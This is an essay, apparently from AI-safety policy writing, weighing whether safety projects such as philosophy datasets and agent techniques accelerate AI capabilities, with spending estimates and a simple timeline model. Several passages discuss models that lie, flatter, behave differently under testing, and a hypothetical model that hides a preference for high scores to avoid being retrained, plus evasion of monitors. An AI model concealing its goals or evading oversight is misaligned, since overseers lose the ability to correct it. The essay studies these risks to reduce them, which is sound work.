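The dataset builder has also proposed philosophy datasets to capability researchers, who often said the material was too far from how people use the models to help much. This is only an anecdote, but the researchers had strong reason to want a dataset that would make their models better in general. It also fits the 2025 experiments in which models trained to imitate mathematical solutions often got worse at other tasks.

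The safety team could produce any of several things while working on options (c) and (d), and some would help a capability team much more than others:

| What the safety team makes | What a capability team could do with it |
|---|---|
| Recordings of philosophers' discussions | Add a tiny amount of text to pretraining |
| Arguments with expert grades | Train models to judge similar arguments |
| Instructions for an AI that grades philosophy | Adapt some of them to grade research plans |
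| A new way to train on questions without checkable answers | Use it for product design, business planning and research judgement |
| A better way for agents to plan and recover from mistakes (option d) | Use it unchanged |

Suppose option (d) lets agents finish 60 out of every 100 long experiments instead of 50. Alignment and capability research would then both get a fifth more finished experiments from the same number of attempts. Labs use most of their AI labour for capability research, so most of the extra experiments would be capability experiments. Keeping the technique private would limit this, but it would also prevent other safety groups from using it.

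Option (c) is much better in this respect, because a capability team would first have to find a way to make philosophical arguments useful for its own work. But the safety team should assess the whole project, not only the files it publishes. If the philosophers' grades are inconsistent and the team invents a new training method to handle this, that method could spread as easily as option (d). The team could publish the dataset and results without the method, as long as other researchers could still check that the dataset works.

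Controlling access may also help. Cooper and colleagues ask people to request LMCA through a form, which gives the researchers some control over who uses it. The form can't keep LMCA from frontier labs, because one of them helped build it and improving the labs' models is part of its purpose. A form like this could still keep a dataset from developers who would use it only to make a stronger model.

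### Whether trust limits a handoff more than skill

The critic's third argument would apply even if conceptual training had no side effects. A lab that hands alignment research to AI has to know that the AI is good at the work and will do it honestly. Current models can flatter users, lie and act against the character their developers intended. The critic expects models to gain the skill as they become more capable, and expects trust to be the harder problem. If so, safety researchers would do better to study how training shapes a model's character, or to work on stopping models from behaving differently when they notice a test.

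Carlsmith's view partly supports this. He separates the ability to do philosophy in a way that people would endorse from the disposition to do it, and worries more about the disposition. A model might understand what people would count as manipulation and still ignore it.

The dataset builder replies that current models are already aligned enough for greater skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, and the builder expects ordinary training to bring the same improvement in conceptual work. Fixing some kinds of misalignment may also resemble capability research. A developer might have to build graders that a model can't fool, which would also make the model more useful in general. Another commenter adds that AI with better research skills could speed up the alignment projects that the critic prefers.

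These replies are convincing for the period before a handoff, when people still check the work. A model that spots a flaw in a researcher's argument is useful even if nobody trusts it, because the researcher can read the objection and decide whether it is right. The TASTE results suggest there is plenty of room to improve here.

The critic has the better argument about the handoff, because nobody will be checking most of the work then. A slightly dishonest model could do more harm if it is persuasive than if it is clumsy. Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal requires both skill and trust, but their argument about skill mostly assumes that someone else has prevented scheming, and conceptual training can't replace that work.

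The critic also points out that some safety efforts need time more than they need better AI. People trying to get a bill through the US Congress would gain little from models six months ahead of today's, whereas labs would find such models very helpful. If conceptual training shortened timelines, the people working on the bill would have less time to pass it. The critic isn't certain that the training would do more harm than good, but thinks it is an unnecessary risk when other projects look equally promising.

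### Better reasoning and scheming

Some supporters of conceptual training worry more about scheming than about timelines. *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* calls scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but predicts that the training will speed up safety work more. williawa (2026) argues the opposite in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, because in williawa's view current models are already somewhat misaligned and poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming.

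For example, a model might have picked up a mild preference for high scores during training. As long as it doesn't reflect on this preference, it may cheat on a few tests and otherwise do as it is told. If it were trained to reason better, it could notice that it cares about scores in general, that its developers plan to train the preference away, and that hiding the preference would help it avoid this. Its goals would be the same, but it would now pursue them coherently. It might then be unsafe even for the narrow tasks that safety researchers rely on.

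The timing of conceptual training therefore matters. One commenter tentatively favours improving conceptual reasoning now, while models still write out much of their thinking and lack the skill to hide a plot in it. People could then see a model discover that its goals differ from theirs, and learn from what they saw. Supporters also argue that successful scheming needs other skills, such as reasoning without a visible trace, and that philosophical training wouldn't improve those skills much. If the training let a lab use a weaker model, that model might be worse at those skills than the one it replaced.

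Both arguments are plausible, and the evidence so far doesn't show which is right. Better reasoning might give a model more reason to scheme without making its scheming more likely to succeed. Even then, people would have to check the model's work more carefully and would get less use from it. The supporters' answer again depends on the lab stopping at the weaker model.

The dataset builder agrees that the most serious side effects may be on skills that companies aren't already training and that would be useful for a takeover. Companies put so much effort into AI R&D that a small philosophy project is unlikely to add much. But hardly anyone is trying to make models better at finding flaws in the systems that control them, so a dataset that taught this could make a large difference.

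Researchers could test for some of this. In *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, WX proposes checking whether improving a desirable quality, such as consistent probabilities, also makes a model more willing or able to deceive. ACCoRD would be a natural place to start because it rewards the kind of coherence that worries williawa. Researchers could train a model to give more consistent answers, then check whether it hides its aims more often when it has a reason to.

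The safety team could run the same test for option (c), alongside its tests of mathematics and coding. It could also choose training material that is less likely to help a model scheme. Arguments about ethics, or about whether a safety claim follows from the evidence, would teach a model little about escaping oversight. The team could leave out detailed discussions of how an AI might defeat its monitors, even though they would be useful to control researchers.

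## How large safety efforts are beside frontier spending

In his third reply, Carlsmith argues that developers already put such massive resources into frontier capabilities that safety efforts can add relatively little. This applies even to projects like the philosophy dataset, which may help capability research as well as safety. He gives no figures, but companies have since disclosed enough for a rough check, which suggests that ordinary safety research speeds up capabilities progress by hours or days. The reply is much weaker for rare ideas that help all AI research, and for dangerous skills that nobody else is training.

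### What frontier developers spend

Anthropic has published the most detail, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and added third-quarter results on 2 November. It spent $17.5 billion on its operations between July and September and had revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The spending figure covers everything from salaries to serving customers, including $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

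Computing was Anthropic's largest cost. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts it at 58 percent of revenue, or about $9.8 billion. That is more than the company spent on computing in the whole first half of the year, when the total was $8.945 billion, nearly four times as high as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

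Part of the latest rise comes from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, quoting the filing, that compute bought at short notice costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts.

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the first-half computing bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If the split stayed the same and nearly all the spending that didn't serve customers went to research, Anthropic was spending about $6.5 billion a quarter on research computing, or $26 billion a year, not counting researchers' pay.

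OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which relies on accounts that a journalist made public. The figure again covers all costs, including serving customers. Close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Rijo describes this as a commitment over the next two decades, which averages roughly $45 billion a year. The commitment suggests that frontier spending will keep growing, but the total shouldn't be compared with this year's safety budgets, and many of the chips will serve customers.

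### What safety efforts spend

Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent. At the third quarter's rate of spending, 6 percent would be worth about $1.6 billion a year. The 6 percent estimate covers one company for one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety.

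Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting such figures regularly, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Anthropic's share may be well above average. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, though other OpenAI teams also worked on safety.

Budgets outside the companies are smaller, and harder to combine into an annual total because they cover different periods. LawZero has commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025.

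A reasonable guess is that outside groups spend $500 million a year on safety, with a range of $200 million to $1 billion. A similar guess for frontier capability research is $100 billion a year, about what four developers the size of Anthropic would spend, with a range of $50 billion to $200 billion. By these guesses, outside safety spending is 0.5 percent of frontier spending, with a range of 0.1 to 2 percent.

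Including the labs' own safety work makes the ratio much higher. If every developer matched Anthropic's 6 percent, safety would get $6 of research computing for every $94 that went to other research, a ratio of 6.4 percent. The estimates range from 0.1 percent, counting only outside groups and using the lowest guess, to about 8 percent, counting everyone and using the highest.

### Turning the ratio into time

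A simple model converts such a ratio into a change in timelines.

1. Frontier effort E produces progress at a rate proportional to E to the power b. If b is 0.5, twice the effort makes progress 1.41 times as fast.
2. Safety groups put in effort s, and a fraction f of it also serves capabilities. Total capability effort becomes E + fs, so progress speeds up by a fraction of about b × f × s/E.
3. A level of capability that would have taken T years arrives sooner by about T × b × f × s/E.

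Suppose that s/E is 0.5 percent, a fifth of safety effort also serves capabilities, b is 0.5, and a dangerous level of AI is three years away. The result is 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.0015 years, which is about half a day. Other inputs give these results:

| Effort counted | s/E | f | b | T | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $1 million project | 0.001% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 year | 32 seconds |
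| Outside groups, favourable inputs | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 years | 47 minutes |
| Outside groups, middle inputs | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 years | 13 hours |
| Outside groups, if all their work serves capabilities | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 3 years | 2.7 days |
| Labs' own safety work | 6.4% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 years | 7 days |
| Labs' own safety work, unfavourable inputs | 6.4% | 0.5 | 1 | 3 years | 35 days |

The value of f is the least certain input. Nobody has measured it, and it surely differs between a project that labels neurons and one that improves agents. Our estimate of b is a little better founded, since 0.5 matches the simple model in which research output grows with the square root of labour. It could be closer to 1 if people, chips and data all grow together, or below 0.5 if researchers mostly duplicate one another's work.

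The model also assumes that a dollar of spillover helps capabilities as much as a dollar that a lab spends on them directly, that the benefit reaches the labs at once, and that nobody else would have done the same work. Labs ignore many published results and would soon have found others themselves, so these assumptions probably make the estimate too high.

Growth in frontier spending would lower the estimate further. Suppose frontier effort triples each year while safety spending stays flat. By the third year, safety's share is a ninth of what it was, and labs make the same progress in less time. The middle estimate falls from 13 hours to about three.

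The labs' own safety work needs a different comparison, because a lab that did none would probably put the chips it uses into capability research. If a fifth of the safety work also serves capabilities, moving chips to safety still takes four fifths of their work away from capabilities. If safety gets 6.4 percent of effort over three years, the net effect is to delay capabilities by about four weeks.

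The formula counts only research, but a researcher can separately add the investment that a successful product attracts. Christiano's figure for ChatGPT is a 2 to 5 percent rise in AI investment. With b at 0.5 and T at three years, that rise would bring powerful AI forward by 11 to 27 days if it lasted. This is close to his own estimate of one to four weeks, so the model gives reasonable results when the extra effort is small and spread across the field.

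### Cheap ideas that spread

The formula averages over research results, which are very uneven. It implies that a typical $1 million project brings powerful AI about half a minute closer. If one such project found an idea that brought powerful AI ten days closer, its value of f would be about 5,500 instead of 0.2. RLHF was such an idea, since it cost little and most estimates of its effect are in weeks.

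Suppose outside groups run 500 projects of $1 million each in a year, and ordinary spillover from all of them together advances frontier capabilities by 4.4 hours. If one project also produces an idea that advances capabilities by ten days (240 hours), that idea accounts for 98 percent of the total. The average across projects is therefore of very little use to a funder assessing a project that might produce such an idea.

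Capability research depends on rare ideas too, so unevenness alone doesn't show that safety groups produce more than their share. But money may be a poor measure of who has the ideas, because most of a frontier lab's budget buys chips, while safety funders have mainly paid salaries. If safety researchers were 5 percent of the people able to invent important methods, 5 percent would be a better value for s/E than 0.5 percent, and the middle estimate would rise from 13 hours to five and a half days.

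*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano as expecting safety research to produce little incidental capabilities progress. His reasons were that safety researchers are few, that they are not trying to speed up progress effectively, and that adding people to the same field brings diminishing returns. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

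A better estimate for a particular idea comes from multiplying how much it speeds up research by how long others would have taken to find it. If a technique makes all capability research 10 percent faster and a lab would have found it three months later, publishing it brings powerful AI forward by about nine days. If nobody would have found it for three years, publishing it brings powerful AI forward by about three and a half months. Labs now run large numbers of AI agents on their own research problems, so they would probably find an obvious technique soon. They may take longer to find an idea that only makes sense to someone who has spent years studying how models work inside.

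The LessWrong critic of conceptual training wants groups that do this kind of work to invite criticism of it and to decide beforehand how they will handle dangerous findings. The example of 500 projects supports planning ahead, because a group that recognised the one important idea and kept it private would avoid nearly all of the harm. But the critic also warns that even a vague description can be enough for others to reproduce a technique, so a group would have to decide whether to keep a finding private before giving talks about it or describing it to funders.

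The safety team's option (d), a general technique for agents, is the clearest case for such a policy. The team would be looking for an idea that works everywhere, so a calculation based on its small budget would be misleading.

### Dangerous skills that nobody else is training

Safety efforts are tiny beside frontier efforts, but frontier efforts go mainly into skills that companies can use or sell. When a safety project trains a skill that hardly anyone else is training, the right comparison is with other work on that skill.

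Suppose developers together spend $2 million a year on some dangerous skill, such as evading the systems that monitor an AI. A safety project spends another $2 million on training that happens to improve the same skill. Effort has doubled, so with b at 0.5, progress on the skill is 1.41 times as fast. A level that was three years away is now about two years and one month away, which is more than ten months sooner. The same project speeds up AI in general by about a minute a year.

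This exaggerates the effect in most cases, because models also gain many skills as their general capabilities improve. If general progress would supply nearly all of the improvement anyway, the project adds little. But the example supports the dataset builder's worry about neglected skills, because it shows that there can be a serious problem even when the figure for overall timelines is reassuring.

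The same arithmetic explains how a small safety project can do much good. Verifying treaties, checking arguments about alignment and detecting sabotage are worth a safety funder's money partly because companies neglect them. A funder who says that $2 million will greatly improve a neglected safety skill should expect it to greatly improve any neglected dangerous skill that the training also teaches. To claim that a dangerous skill will barely improve, the funder needs evidence that the training doesn't teach it.

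The dataset builder points out that much of alignment research, such as writing code for experiments and setting them up to run quickly on the available chips, closely resembles capability research. Companies already train AI hard on these tasks, so an outside group that tried to improve it further would cause little harm but also achieve little. The builder thinks this redundancy is a stronger reason than any externality to leave such work alone.

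So a safety team needs two estimates for each project. The first is the project's effort as a share of all frontier effort, which shows its effect on timelines. The second is the project's effort relative to the effort on each dangerous skill it might improve. This second ratio hardly applies to option (b), the forecasting tool, but it matters more than the first for option (c).

### Many contributions together

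*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own effect as marginal, the accelerations "would quickly add up". The middle estimate already includes their sum. Five hundred projects a year that each speed up AI progress by 32 seconds add up to 4.4 hours a year, or 13 hours over three years. With the same b, f and T, the total would reach a month only if outside safety spending were more than a quarter of frontier spending.

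One of the post's defenders illustrates how early gains grow by imagining a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which would compound at 20 percent a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But if all AI investment grows at 20 percent, the share due to the discovery stays the same.

The "small increase" in the post's graph is far larger than any ordinary safety project would produce. A commenter noticed that it equals all the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

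The post argues more convincingly that because a group can advance capabilities in the name of alignment without asking anyone else, the groups that go ahead will tend to be those most confident that their own work is harmless. Suppose ten groups could each pursue the same risky technique, and the true value of f is 0.5. If their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9 and only those with estimates below 0.3 proceed, every group that does the work has underestimated its side effects. Asking people outside the project to estimate f would help, especially people who don't stand to gain from the grant.

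The same commenter pointed out that a small side effect means a project needs less benefit to be worth doing, but is not itself a reason to advance capabilities. Anthropic's large spending on computing therefore doesn't justify a project with no clear safety benefit.

### Developers with smaller budgets

The LessWrong critic suggests that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may be easier to advance than the leading closed models and may also be dangerous. Open-weight developers generally have less money, so the same safety work is larger relative to their own effort.

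If all open-weight developers together spend $5 billion a year on capability research, outside safety work worth $500 million is 10 percent of that. With f at 0.2 and b at 0.5, that work would bring a given open-weight model forward by 11 days over three years, compared with half a day for the closed frontier. These inputs are invented, but for the same amount of safety work, halving the developers' budgets would double the effect.

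The true difference could be larger, because open-weight developers depend more on what others publish. Frontier labs keep many of their best methods secret, whereas academic and non-profit safety groups usually publish theirs, often with code. A safety group's paper might therefore give a smaller company a training method that OpenAI or Anthropic already had. But open-weight developers also learn from the leading companies' products and papers, and if they would soon have copied the method from those, the safety group's paper changes little.

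An open-weight model may be less dangerous than the best closed model at any given time, but its developer can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it, and others can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. The safety group should therefore consider how a method would help the developers most likely to use it. If the method would let a small company build a much better agent, comparing the project with Anthropic's budget is irrelevant.

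### Whether the argument contradicts itself

The critic also says that some supporters of conceptual training hold three inconsistent beliefs. They think AI is easy to improve at the skills alignment research needs, because labs have neglected them. They usually accept that these skills overlap with those needed for capability research. And they say outsiders can hardly speed up capabilities, because companies have spent billions and already found the easy gains. The critic argues that if the neglected skills overlap with capabilities, improving them must be an easy way to improve capabilities that companies have missed.

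The critic says supporters could either deny the overlap, which the critic finds implausible, or accept that the neglected skills are hard to improve. In the second case, the work would probably fail and do no harm beyond wasting money and time.

The dataset builder's comparison with Ainu, an endangered language, offers a third way. An Ainu speaker could make AI much better at debating ethics in Ainu without being able to improve its debating in English.

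Suppose a model's score in a debate is its general reasoning multiplied by its command of the language. In this invented example, its general reasoning is 80, and its command is 100 percent in English and 30 percent in Ainu, so it scores 80 in English and 24 in Ainu. If the speaker trains it on recordings and stories until its command of Ainu reaches 90 percent, its Ainu score triples to 72 and its English score stays at 80. Raising the English score would require better general reasoning, which the companies are already working on as hard as they can.

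All three beliefs are true in this example. Debating in Ainu is easy to improve, it relies heavily on a general skill, and that skill is hard to improve further. The critic wrongly assumes that the easy gain must come from the part that the two tasks share.

Philosophy may have similar gaps. The builder reports that people can often get models to do much better on fairly narrow philosophical tasks just by changing the prompt, which suggests the models already have much of the skill they need.

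This reply shows that the three beliefs are compatible, but not that all three are true of any particular dataset. The criticism still applies when the weakness is in general reasoning, which may be the case for many of the weaknesses that matter for alignment research.

The safety team could test whether its philosophy dataset would fix a weakness specific to safety arguments or a more general one. It could write 200 flawed arguments about AI safety, then rewrite each with the same flaw but a different subject, such as bridge design or the choice of a training method. If a model finds 90 percent of the flaws in the engineering versions but only 50 percent in the safety versions, it already has the general skill, so training on safety arguments should have little effect elsewhere. If it finds 50 percent in both, it lacks the general skill. If training then raised both scores to 90 percent,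 the team would also have made the model a better judge of training methods, and the team's small budget would not indicate how much that could speed up capability research.

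## Weighing a speed-up against a gain in safety

Few people would object to the safety team's philosophy dataset if it brought powerful AI 30 seconds closer, but many would if it had a real chance of producing a training method that works on everything. Proposed rules for such cases range from avoiding speed-ups almost entirely to accepting any speed-up that comes with a large enough gain in safety.

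### Avoiding speed-ups, or trading them for safety

The 2022 Pragmatic AI Safety series recommends that researchers avoid advancing general capabilities, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency. It doesn't count specialised uses of AI, such as climate modelling, as general capabilities. It also argues that anyone who claims that a method improves safety should measure its effect on general capabilities, and show that safety improved by more than the usual trend would predict.

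The series illustrates this with image recognition. Models that recognise ordinary images better are usually also better at noticing unfamiliar ones, which is a safety skill. So a researcher could appear to make progress on safety just by building a better image model. But if the trend continued, even a model that recognised every ordinary image would score only about 88 out of 100 at noticing unfamiliar ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Researchers would need methods aimed at the safety skill itself to score higher.

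The main reason for the rule is that lowering one risk by raising another makes little sense, especially if the safety field is about to grow. The series also argues that researchers can choose from more than a dozen lines of work that barely affect capabilities. It accepts that a speed-up might be worth it if safety research couldn't otherwise progress. It also argues that researchers needn't worry much about safer products selling better, because anyone who avoided every indirect effect on capabilities couldn't even discuss AI's dangers in public.

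*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also allows exceptions, but only when the case for them is "overwhelming". It is written for people who see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, and it compares speeding up AI to stealing, which most people would excuse only on very strong evidence that it was necessary. It argues that ordinary arguments are not enough, mainly because investors, journals and employers all reward capability work, so people will find plausible excuses for it more easily than objections.

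A commenter who had worked in two alignment groups replied that the incentives there were mostly the opposite, because alignment researchers feel uneasy about contributing to a disaster and their friends and colleagues think more highly of safety work. Each description is probably accurate for some people. A team that hopes to be hired by a frontier lab has more reason than other teams to distrust its own arguments.

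In a forum exchange after ChatGPT's release, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RLHF said he would rather have ten units of safety progress and one unit of capability progress than one unit of safety progress alone. He proposed judging a project by its safety progress minus X times the speed-up, where X is the value of the lost time. He complained that people who worried about externalities had not produced reasonable estimates of either the safety progress or the harm from the speed-up.

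A defender of the 2022 rule replied that the balance of safety and capability may be the right standard for judging results, but people shouldn't use it to make decisions. In the defender's view, researchers are uncertain, face competition and want to believe their own work is good, so they will do better if they aim for minimal side effects. It is reasonable to worry about how people would use the balance, but the rule also requires judgement. The defender was counting general skill and thought that research on honesty had no side effects on capabilities. The RLHF researcher was counting commercial value and thought it had large ones, because companies hesitate to release AI that confidently says false things.

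The RLHF researcher did accept a stricter rule against building bigger models sooner to study their dangers. Building them sooner speeds up capabilities on purpose, and researchers could do most of the same safety work later, once such models existed anyway. But if they avoided every method that speeds up capabilities as a side effect, some of the safety work would never happen.

### What a team gives up by refusing

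*A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, a post by the builder of the decision theory dataset, considers researchers who drop a safety project to avoid a speed-up. It argues that the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the safety work they give up, is usually greater than the harm the speed-up would have done.

The sizes of the two fields make this plausible. The earlier guesses were $500 million a year for outside safety work and $100 billion for frontier capability research. A $1 million project adds 0.2 percent to outside safety work. If a fifth of the project also serves capabilities, it adds 0.0002 percent to capability research. The first increase is 1,000 times as large as the second. Counting the labs' own safety research would reduce the ratio to about 70.

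So refusing the project makes sense only if a 1 percent increase in capability research does at least 70 times as much harm as a 1 percent increase in safety research does good. That could still be true if most safety work achieves nothing, or if the project might produce one of the rare ideas that help all AI research.

The argument also assumes that the team would otherwise do nothing useful. The LessWrong critic of conceptual training wants the team to choose a less risky project instead. The dataset builder replies that every project has some drawback, so naming an alternative doesn't settle anything. That is true, but the team can compare the two projects. If the philosophy dataset adds 10 units of safety but takes away 1 through lost time, an alternative that adds 9.5 with no side effect is better by 0.5.

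### The trade for the team's four options

Suppose that one extra month before powerful AI arrives lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Losing a day then raises it by about 0.017 points. The middle estimate was that all outside safety groups together bring powerful AI forward by about half a day over three years, which raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.008 points. If those groups also lower it by 3 points in the same three years, the reduction is 360 times the increase.

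A speed-up of six months would cost 3 points and cancel out everything the groups had achieved. An ordinary project is very unlikely to cause one, but a small chance can still matter more than the ordinary spillover. This table uses invented figures for both, and gives the costs in millionths of a percentage point:

| Option | Ordinary time lost | Cost of that time | Chance of a six-month speed-up | Benefit needed, counting both |
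|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Neuron labels | 1 second | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 |
| (b) Forecasting tool | 10 seconds | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 32 |
| (c) Philosophy dataset | 30 seconds | 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 306 |
| (d) Agent technique | 3 minutes | 35 | 1 in 100 | 30,035 |

If outside groups spend $1.5 billion over the three years to gain their 3 points, an average $1 million project gains 2,000 millionths of a point. The neuron labels cost $175,000, and an average project of that size would gain 350 millionths. Options (a), (b) and (c) would be worth doing if they were about as good as the average project, but option (d) would have to be 15 times as good as the average.

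Option (c) is the uncertain one. It passes if the chance of a six-month speed-up is 1 in 10,000 but fails if it is 1 in 1,000, and nobody can confidently tell such small chances apart. But the team can lower the chance, for instance by using only existing training methods.

The trade also leaves out harms other than lost time. If williawa is right that better conceptual reasoning would make AI more likely to scheme, people couldn't safely get as much help from it on narrower tasks. Option (c) would then need a second deduction for the lost safety work, and that deduction could be far larger than the one for the 30 seconds.

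### What a month is worth

The value of time, X, depends mainly on how much safety work extra labour can speed up. If an alignment project needs 36 months and has only 35, hiring about 3 percent more people or buying more AI labour might make up the difference. But having more researchers doesn't allow a legislature to pass a law sooner. Treaties need rounds of talks, and technology for verifying them needs trials at real data centres.

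Suppose that powerful AI is 36 months away and that a law to control it will take between 24 and 48 months, with every length in that range equally likely. The law has a 50 percent chance of being ready in time. If AI arrives a month sooner, the chance falls to about 46 percent. If having the law in time would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, losing that month raises that chance by about 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 in the team's calculation.

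In the same example, losing a month would make no difference if AI were five years away, because the law would be finished anyway, or if AI were 20 months away, because the law would already be too late. Time matters most when slow work is on course to finish at about the moment people need it.

The LessWrong critic calls anything that shortens timelines a "force-minimizer", because it has the same effect as taking workers away from every project that needs time, such as raising money for a new alignment technique or persuading the public to support a pause. The critic accepts that AI labour could make up much of the loss in some areas, but not in most of the work they find most promising. As AI makes research faster, a growing share of X will come from laws, agreements and physical equipment.

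One recent model suggests that time can be worth fairly little when research is the main constraint. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator limits how much service the customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent without delaying any capability.

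Of the rules Gan tested that also took compute from capability research, the best did at most about one point better. But the regulator's limit on delay restricts how much a slowdown could achieve, and the model doesn't cover laws or treaties. Delay also adds risk in the model, because people spend longer exposed to the danger at each level of capability. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by fixing safety research's share of compute before anyone knows how productive that research will be, unless it also advances capabilities.

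### Whether the time is lost early or late

A month is worth more to safety researchers when they have more labour. If 2,000 people work on safety now, they do 167 worker-years of work in a month. The lab in the earlier example, with 20 percent of its AI labour on safety, would get ten times as many worker-years from a month of crunch time.

An early speed-up that only makes crunch time start sooner removes one of the less valuable months before it. A technique that labs still depend on during crunch time also shortens crunch time itself. If the technique makes all capability research 10 percent faster, and labs would not otherwise have found it by then, a 12-month crunch time shrinks to about 11 months. This is another reason to be more careful with option (d) than with a project that only attracts some investment today.

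Losing a month early may set back slow work such as legislation just as much as losing a month late. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt notes that better coordination between labs or governments helps only if it comes before the need for safety work is greatest. Negotiators who lose a month now may still be a month behind when that need peaks.

Some early speed-ups might do good. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* imagined a button that would produce half of all the remaining capability research at once, followed by a pause long enough for powerful AI to arrive on its original date. Safety researchers would lose no time and would have much better models to study during the pause. But this works only if the early progress doesn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries, and ChatGPT's release probably attracted more money. The commenter thought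 that in most real cases the lost time would matter more than the benefit of avoiding a later jump in capabilities.

### AI for safety as cover for racing

A lab could use the promise of AI-driven safety research as a reason not to slow down. Williams (2026) makes a related charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and it has supported much of AI safety research. The charge could be true even if no one is acting in bad faith, because people who expect AI to solve alignment have less reason to demand that companies stop, and so do people who work for those companies.

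*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the more cynical charge that companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to companies, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Company leaders had also given the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a company that sincerely fears AI and plans to use it for safety can still race to develop it.

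Competition makes that outcome likely. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who said the race between labs and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge also shows that a company can announce a plan for automated alignment research and then give it very little compute.

The cover objection can be much more serious than technical spillover. Suppose a prominent safety programme makes labs 1 percentage point less likely to agree to a six-month slowdown, because they can point to the programme instead. At 0.5 points per month, the expected loss is 0.03 points. That is nearly four times the loss from the half-day speed-up attributed to all outside groups together, and it could occur even if the programme produced no useful techniques.

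One reply is to object to the racing rather than the research. The RLHF researcher argued that people should criticise labs for generating excitement about a product, not for the safety work that improved it. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained an assistant very like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT's release and used it for research with hardly any publicity. This reply works for a group that can separate its research from the company's plans, but it is less convincing for one whose results appear in a lab's launch announcements. Before agreeing to help, such a group could ask the lab to publish how it divides its AI labour.

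### Distraction from slowing down

Even a sincere effort to use AI for safety research could draw people and money away from capability restraint. Someone who spends a year building an automated alignment researcher can't spend it working on a treaty, and a government that hears about a promising technical solution may see less need for a treaty.

Carlsmith has since written much more about restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) treats it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with safety research and the ability to judge risk. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use a lot of restraint as AI approached great power. He criticises people who reject restraint even when human survival requires it, because their position then amounts to "our plan is to die".

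Carlsmith most strongly favours "building the brakes", which means making it possible to slow down if stronger evidence shows this is necessary. This partly answers the objection, because AI labour can help build the brakes. For example, the team's forecasting tool could help officials recognise when to use them. The essay also shows that someone can support both plans. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes that he speaks only for himself.

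But supporting both plans in an essay is easier than funding both. A funder could check whether one plan is distracting it from the other by comparing how much of its budget goes to each, and by asking whether its technical projects would still be useful during a pause, as the neuron labels would be. A project that helps only if labs keep building stronger models does more to commit people to building them.

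### One group's risk for everyone

The harm from a speed-up falls on people who never agreed to it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares a speed-up to stealing, and the comparison is persuasive partly because victims of theft didn't agree to their loss either. A thief can't justify taking their money by showing that it went to a good cause.

The RLHF researcher replied that he did not think the end justifies the means, but that most of the good reasons for strict moral rules don't apply here. A thief takes something from a definite victim, whereas a slight speed-up changes a risk that everyone already faces, and the same people get the safety benefit. Refusing to do the safety work also imposes a risk on everyone without asking them.

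This reply is strong when the speed-up is tiny and the benefit likely, but it doesn't settle who should choose X. A team that thinks a month is worth 0.1 points will accept projects that look reckless to someone who thinks it is worth 2. A fair response is to use the higher figure. At 2 points a month, option (c) would need a benefit of about 1,200 millionths of a point, still below the average of 2,000. Option (d) would need about 120,000, or 60 times the average. A team that accepted only projects that pass at the higher figure would be much less at fault if its own estimate of a month's value turned out to be wrong.

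### Practices that lower the cost

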